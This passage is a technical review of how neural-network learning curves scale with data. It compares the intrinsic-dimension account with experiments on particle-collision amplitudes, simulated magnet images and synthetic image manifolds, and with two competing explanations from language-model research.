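Real learning curves are far steeper than they would be if every input number counted as a dimension. A colour image in CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers, so the noise-free exponent 4/d would be 0.0013, and halving the error would take about 10^231 times as much data. *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* (Čadež and Kim, 2025) collects published exponents for image classifiers, including a range of 0.26 to 1.22 from Bahri and colleagues. At 0.26, halving the error takes about 14 times as much data.

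### The intrinsic-dimension account

In an early explanation, *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed that a trained network maps its inputs to a surface of low dimension d, which keeps only the features relevant to the task. Extra weights divide this surface into smaller regions, and the usual argument from local linear fits gives a squared error that falls like N^(−4/d), where N is the number of weights. The exponent is the same for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, because for small errors its excess over the lowest possible value also grows with the square of the error.

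This prediction concerns network size when data is unlimited, not sample size. Sharma and Kaplan noted that published exponents for sample size were often similar to those for network size, and usually slightly larger. Bahri and colleagues later tested directly whether the exponent for sample size is 4/d, using teacher–student experiments.

A test on real data needs a separate measurement of d, or the account would be circular. Sharma and Kaplan used the two-nearest-neighbours method, TwoNN:

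1. Run about 12,000 inputs through a trained network and record the outputs of its last hidden layer, which gives one vector per input.
2. For each vector, divide the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest.
3. If the vectors are spread evenly over a d-dimensional surface at this scale, the share of them with a ratio above μ is μ^(−d). The logarithm of this share, plotted against log μ, is a straight line with slope −d.

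Half of the ratios exceed 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.07 in ten and 1.014 in fifty, so in high dimensions the estimate depends on very small differences in distance. On synthetic data, the method was fairly reliable up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimated the dimension above that.

The account fit artificial targets well. Sharma and Kaplan trained students to imitate random teacher networks with 2 to 19 relevant inputs, and 4 divided by the measured exponent closely matched the measured dimension. It matched the number of relevant inputs less well, because the measured dimension was usually smaller than that number. The random teachers were rather simple functions, and the gap narrowed when Sharma and Kaplan picked the most nonlinear of 5,000. When they replaced the squared error with other powers p of the error, the exponent changed to 2p/d, as the local linear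 fits imply.

The results on real data were mixed. For small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the measured dimension was about 16, which agreed well with the exponent. On other image sets, overfitting obscured the power law. For GPT-type language models, the exponent for network size was about 0.076, which implies a dimension of 53, but the dimension measured in GPT-2 was above 90. A dimension of 90 predicts an exponent of at least 0.044, so the result is compatible with 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent but not as an estimate of it.

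### Particle collisions with a known dimension

Bahl and colleagues provide the best recent test, because physics fixes the dimension of the data before any training. They train networks on nearly noise-free labels to predict the squared amplitude of a particle collision, which determines how likely the collision is to produce given particles with given momenta.

A collision with n_f outgoing particles involves n_f + 2 particles in all, each with three components of momentum. Conservation of energy and momentum removes four of these numbers. Six more are irrelevant because the amplitude stays the same if we rotate the whole collision or view it from a moving frame. The intrinsic dimension is therefore

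d = 3(n_f + 2) − 4 − 6 = 3n_f − 4

Bahl and colleagues studied eleven processes, using fully connected networks of 100 to a million weights and training sets of ten to about a million examples. The table shows the fitted sample-size exponents for networks with a million weights. Its last column gives the smoothness s at which the noise-free formula, 2s/d, would equal the fitted exponent.

| Outgoing particles | Dimension d | Lower bound 4/d | Fitted exponent | Implied s |
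|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z boson, gluon | 2 | 2.00 | 2.24 | 2.2 |
| W and Z bosons | 2 | 2.00 | 1.72 | 1.7 |
| Top quark, antitop quark, Higgs boson | 5 | 0.80 | 1.93 | 4.8 |
| Two photons, gluon | 5 | 0.80 | 1.45 | 3.6 |
| Z boson, two gluons | 5 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 3.2 |
| W and Z bosons, gluon | 5 | 0.80 | 1.26 | 3.2 |
| Two W bosons, Z boson | 5 | 0.80 | 1.23 | 3.1 |
| Z boson, three gluons | 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
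| Two photons, two gluons | 8 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 3.9 |
| W and Z bosons, two gluons | 8 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 3.7 |
| Z boson, four gluons | 11 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 4.2 |

Ten of the eleven exponents are above the bound of 4/d. The exponents shrink as the dimension rises, and at d = 8 three quite different processes have nearly the same exponent. But with three or more outgoing particles, every exponent is at least one and a half times the bound. One likely reason is that these amplitudes are very smooth away from their singularities, so the networks can fit some of the curvature that the derivation of the bound leaves out.

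The exception is the production of a W and a Z boson. Bahl and colleagues suggest that this may be because its amplitude has sharper singularities than that of the other two-particle process, and a local linear fit works badly near them. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two processes.

The top-quark process also stands out, with an exponent well above the others at d = 5. Its networks predicted the amplitude, whereas the other networks predicted the logarithm of the amplitude. The errors are on different scales, so the steeper slope may not reflect the physics.

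Another difficulty is that the number of inputs rises with the intrinsic dimension. The networks receive one input for each pair of particles, so there are 6, 10, 15 and 21 inputs as the number of outgoing particles goes from two to five. The amplitudes also become more complicated. The intrinsic-dimension account predicts the flattening, but this experiment cannot separate the effect of intrinsic dimension from the effects of the other two changes.

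Extra weights made little difference to the slope. For the Z boson with four gluons, the exponent was 0.79 with 10,000 weights and 0.77 with either 100,000 or a million. The million-weight network had more weights than examples throughout the range, and the 10,000-weight network had more for only part of it. Very small networks did worse because their error levelled off. For example, the 100-weight network for the top-quark process had an exponent of 1.73 but stopped improving at an error of about 0.0008.

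Too little training can also produce a plateau. An earlier study found that networks for a top-quark process stopped improving at around 10,000 examples. Bahl and colleagues attribute this to a limit of 100 passes over the data. With longer training, the error kept falling.

### A second architecture

Bahl and colleagues repeated two of the sweeps with a transformer that treats identical particles interchangeably and has the symmetries of special relativity built in.

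| Process | Lower bound 4/d | Fully connected network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quark, antitop quark, Higgs boson | 0.80 | 1.93 | 1.30 |
| Z boson, four gluons | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

Both architectures satisfy the bound, but neither has a consistently steeper learning curve. On the top-quark process, the transformer was hard to tune and its learning curve did not follow a power law closely, so its lower exponent may be due to poor optimisation.

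The transformer did better with four gluons, which are identical particles. According to the fitted curves, its error was about a fifth of the other network's at 1,000 examples and about a tenth at 100,000. Bahl and colleagues conclude that the architecture improves accuracy without significantly changing the exponent. However, the exponents, 0.91 for the transformer and 0.77 for the other network, differ by about four times their combined fitting uncertainty, so the architecture probably did change the exponent. The uncertainties include variation between repeated runs, but not the effect of better tuning.

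For practical planning, a measured exponent is much more useful than the bound. Bahl and colleagues trained two small networks on the process with two photons and two gluons, one with about 100 examples and the other with about 320. The errors were 0.123 and 0.042, which gives an exponent of 0.94. Extrapolating from these results, they predicted that the error would reach 0.001 at 17,000 examples, and it did. Extrapolating from the same point with the bound of 0.5 gives 560,000 examples, about 30 times too many.

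### Images generated from a few parameters

The amplitude networks have at most 21 inputs. Čadež and Kim's network has 20,000, though they did not set out to test the role of dimension. Each example is a simulated magnet made of two thin layers, with one picture of 100 by 100 pixels per layer. The network predicts one of the three physical parameters varied in the simulation: the twist angle between the layers, the strength of the coupling between neighbouring spins, or the strength of the spins' tendency to point out of the plane.

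If these three parameters determine the pictures, the inputs lie on a surface of at most three dimensions, and 4/d is at least 1.33. If d were the number of pixels, 4/d would be 0.0002. For fully connected networks with a million weights, the fitted trends give exponents of about 2.0 for the twist angle, 1.6 for the out-of-plane preference and 1.4 for the coupling. These are all far above 0.0002, so the number of pixels does not set the exponent.

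The intrinsic dimension of the pictures does not fully determine the exponent either, since the three targets share the same pictures but give different ones. Čadež and Kim measured no intrinsic dimension and describe the power laws as largely unexplained. The value of 4/3 is also uncertain, because magnetic patterns can change abruptly as a parameter varies, in which case the surface would not be smooth.

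Larger networks had steeper slopes in this study. The exponent for the coupling ranged from 0.8 to 1.8 as the width grew from 4 to 512 neurons per hidden layer. Overparameterisation probably does not explain the difference, because every network had more weights than examples in the range where the power laws were clearest, below about 29,000 examples. Even the narrowest had about 80,000 weights, because each neuron in its first layer reads 20,000 pixels. A more likely reason is that the narrow networks had to pass all the relevant information through as few as four neurons.

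Čadež and Kim also found that fully connected networks tended to have steeper learning curves than a standard convolutional network and a vision transformer. For the twist angle, errors with large training sets approached the limit of 32-bit arithmetic, so it is unclear whether the steepest curves would have continued to fall.

In *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, Koulakis and Seibold (2026) built image sets whose intrinsic dimension they could set exactly. In one set, simple shapes move, turn and change size within a 4,096-pixel picture. The researchers varied the intrinsic dimension from 1 to 4 by allowing between one and four kinds of change, while keeping the number of pixels fixed.

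They tested manifold fitting rather than regression. A manifold-fitting method tries to recover the surface that the images lie on. They measured error as the largest distance from any point on the true surface to the fitted one. One theorem gives a best worst-case rate of n^(−2/(2+d)) for this problem, and another gives a bound of about n^(−1/d) for a particular algorithm. The measured slopes were closer to 1/d than to 2/(2+d). With four dimensions, for example, these values are 0.25 and 0.33.

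The slope of 1/d probably reflects the fitting method, which used flat patches. According to work that Koulakis and Seibold cite, second-order curved patches would give 2/d. Koulakis and Seibold also trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. They took its settings from earlier work and did not tune them for the task, and its slope was 1/d or shallower. The same surface can therefore give different slopes depending on how well a method fits it locally, much as in the amplitude study. These slopes are not comparable with 4/d, which applies to the average squared error of a regression.

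### When a measured dimension misleads

Even an accurate estimate of the dimension can predict the wrong slope if the target has a simple structure. *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2022), the journal version of the original study, includes a target that is the sum of three functions, each with its own three inputs. The measured dimension was 7.3, which predicts an exponent of 0.55 for network size. The actual exponent was 1.5, close to the 4/3 expected for a single three-input function. The network can fit each function separately, so the function with the most inputs determines the slope, as in Stone's theory of additive targets.

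The estimated dimension also depends on where it is measured. For CIFAR-10, Spigler and colleagues estimated a dimension of about 35 from the raw images, compared with about 16 in the small convolutional networks. Sharma and Kaplan cite about 8 for more powerful networks. The corresponding values of 4/d are 0.11, 0.25 and 0.5. The exponent for the more powerful networks is about 0.5, which matches the last value, although Sharma and Kaplan caution that the comparison is not clean. But if the relevant dimension is known only after training, it cannot be used to predict the learning curve in advance.

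Text poses a further problem because its dimension depends on the scale at which it is measured. In GPT-2, the measured dimension was above 90 across many separate passages but about 7 within a single passage of 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments). Sharma and Kaplan conclude that a single number may not describe such data well. In the first attention layer, the dimension was between 50 and 80, which would have matched the predicted 53, but they decided against using that layer because it does not yet contain all the information the model uses to predict the next token.

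The shape of the surface also causes errors. TwoNN underestimates the dimension of points in a cube, where points near the faces and corners have fewer neighbours, and often overestimates the dimension of a curved torus. Koulakis and Seibold found that the image surfaces became more curved and came closer to intersecting themselves in the deeper layers of their autoencoder, which could distort any estimate based on neighbours. When Bahl and colleagues applied TwoNN to the last hidden layer of their networks, it recovered the known dimension well for most processes, with the larger deviations mainly at dimensions 8 and 11.

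### Explanations from language models

Language models predict the next discrete token in a text rather than perform regression on a smooth surface, but research on them has produced two other explanations of power-law learning curves.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) calculates the exponent from two properties of the text. Uncertainty about the next token falls like n^(−γ), where n is now the number of preceding tokens seen. The correlation between two tokens falls like n^(−β), where n is the distance between them.

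1. In a training text of P tokens, random fluctuations in the measured correlations have a size of about P^(−1/2).
2. A correlation at distance n stands out from these fluctuations only if n^(−β) is larger than P^(−1/2). The model can therefore use context up to a length of about P^(1/(2β)).
3. If the model quickly learns to use all the context within that length, the main source of error is the context beyond it. Substituting the length into n^(−γ) gives an error of order P^(−γ/(2β)).

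For TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. At that rate, ten times as much text lets the model use about 3.7 times as much context and lowers the loss by about 35%. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Both predictions agreed, within the uncertainties, with the learning curves of transformers trained from scratch. The curves for different context lengths also fell onto a single curve when rescaled according to the theory, which is a stricter test than matching one slope.

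The theory's parameters are not fitted to the learning curve it predicts. However, γ is estimated from the losses of trained models, because nobody can count enough long contexts directly, so it is not fully independent of learning. The experiments also reach only a few tens of tokens of usable context. Cagnetta and colleagues expect much worse exponents for kernels and shallow networks, because longer contexts have more dimensions and these methods would learn to use those contexts too slowly for the third step to hold. The theory therefore assumes that deep networks avoid the curse within the usable context, but does not explain how.

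By contrast, Liu and Gore (2026) argue in their position paper *Neural Scaling Universality* that the exponents are the same for a wide range of data, and that the data affects only the constants in front of the power laws. They attribute this mainly to softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. When the correct probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens, the gradients shrink as training proceeds, and the gap between the loss and its limit falls as (training time)^(−1/3). If every step uses new text, training time is roughly proportional to the amount of data, so the sample-size exponent is also 1/3.

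Liu and Gore show that curves with this exponent fit published losses from several families of language models. For one of these families, Chinchilla, earlier fits that estimated the exponent gave 0.28 and 0.37. Good fits with a fixed exponent are weaker evidence than fits that estimate it, because other exponents might fit as well. The comparison also covers only language models, so it provides little evidence about very different kinds of data. The softmax mechanism does not apply to regression with squared error, where the amplitude exponents range from 0.77 to 2.24 depending on the process.

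Some of the disagreement about language comes from how researchers fit the curves. Liu and Gore subtract an estimated limit from the loss before measuring the slope. Cagnetta and colleagues compare their prediction with the slope of the total loss, and the exponent of 0.076 that Sharma and Kaplan use comes from a power law with no constant term. Suppose the limit is 2 and the loss falls from 3 to 2.5. The part above the limit has halved, but the total has fallen by only 17%, so on a log-log plot the first slope is nearly four times the second. The choice matters for the intrinsic-dimension account, in which an exponent of 0.076 implies 53 dimensions and an exponent of 1/3 implies 12.

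### Observations that would separate the explanations

Several mechanisms could explain a single power law, but they imply different effects on the slope when one property of the data changes and the rest stay fixed.

The image sets of Koulakis and Seibold would test the effect of intrinsic dimension on regression more cleanly than the particle collisions, since the number of pixels does not change with d. For a generic target with s = 2 and no noise, the exponent should fall from 4 to 2, 1.33 and 1 as d goes from 1 to 4. A second target on the same images could depend only on the position of the shape. Both targets should have the same exponent if the dimension of the images determines it, but the second should have a larger exponent at d = 4 if the structure of the task does.

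For language, researchers could train the same model on texts with different γ and β. The statistical account predicts that the exponent will follow γ/(2β), while Liu and Gore predict that only the constant will change. The existing results for TinyStories and Wikipedia suggest that the exponent depends on the text, but the two predicted exponents, 0.185 ± 0.013 and 0.141 ± 0.025, are too close to settle the question. A fair comparison would also have to treat the limiting loss the same way for every text.

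Training repeatedly on a fixed text would be another test. Liu and Gore suggest that once a data set is good and varied enough, more training steps may keep lowering the loss without new text. In Cagnetta and colleagues' account, the number of distinct tokens limits how much context the model can use, so the loss should level off at a value set by the size of the text.
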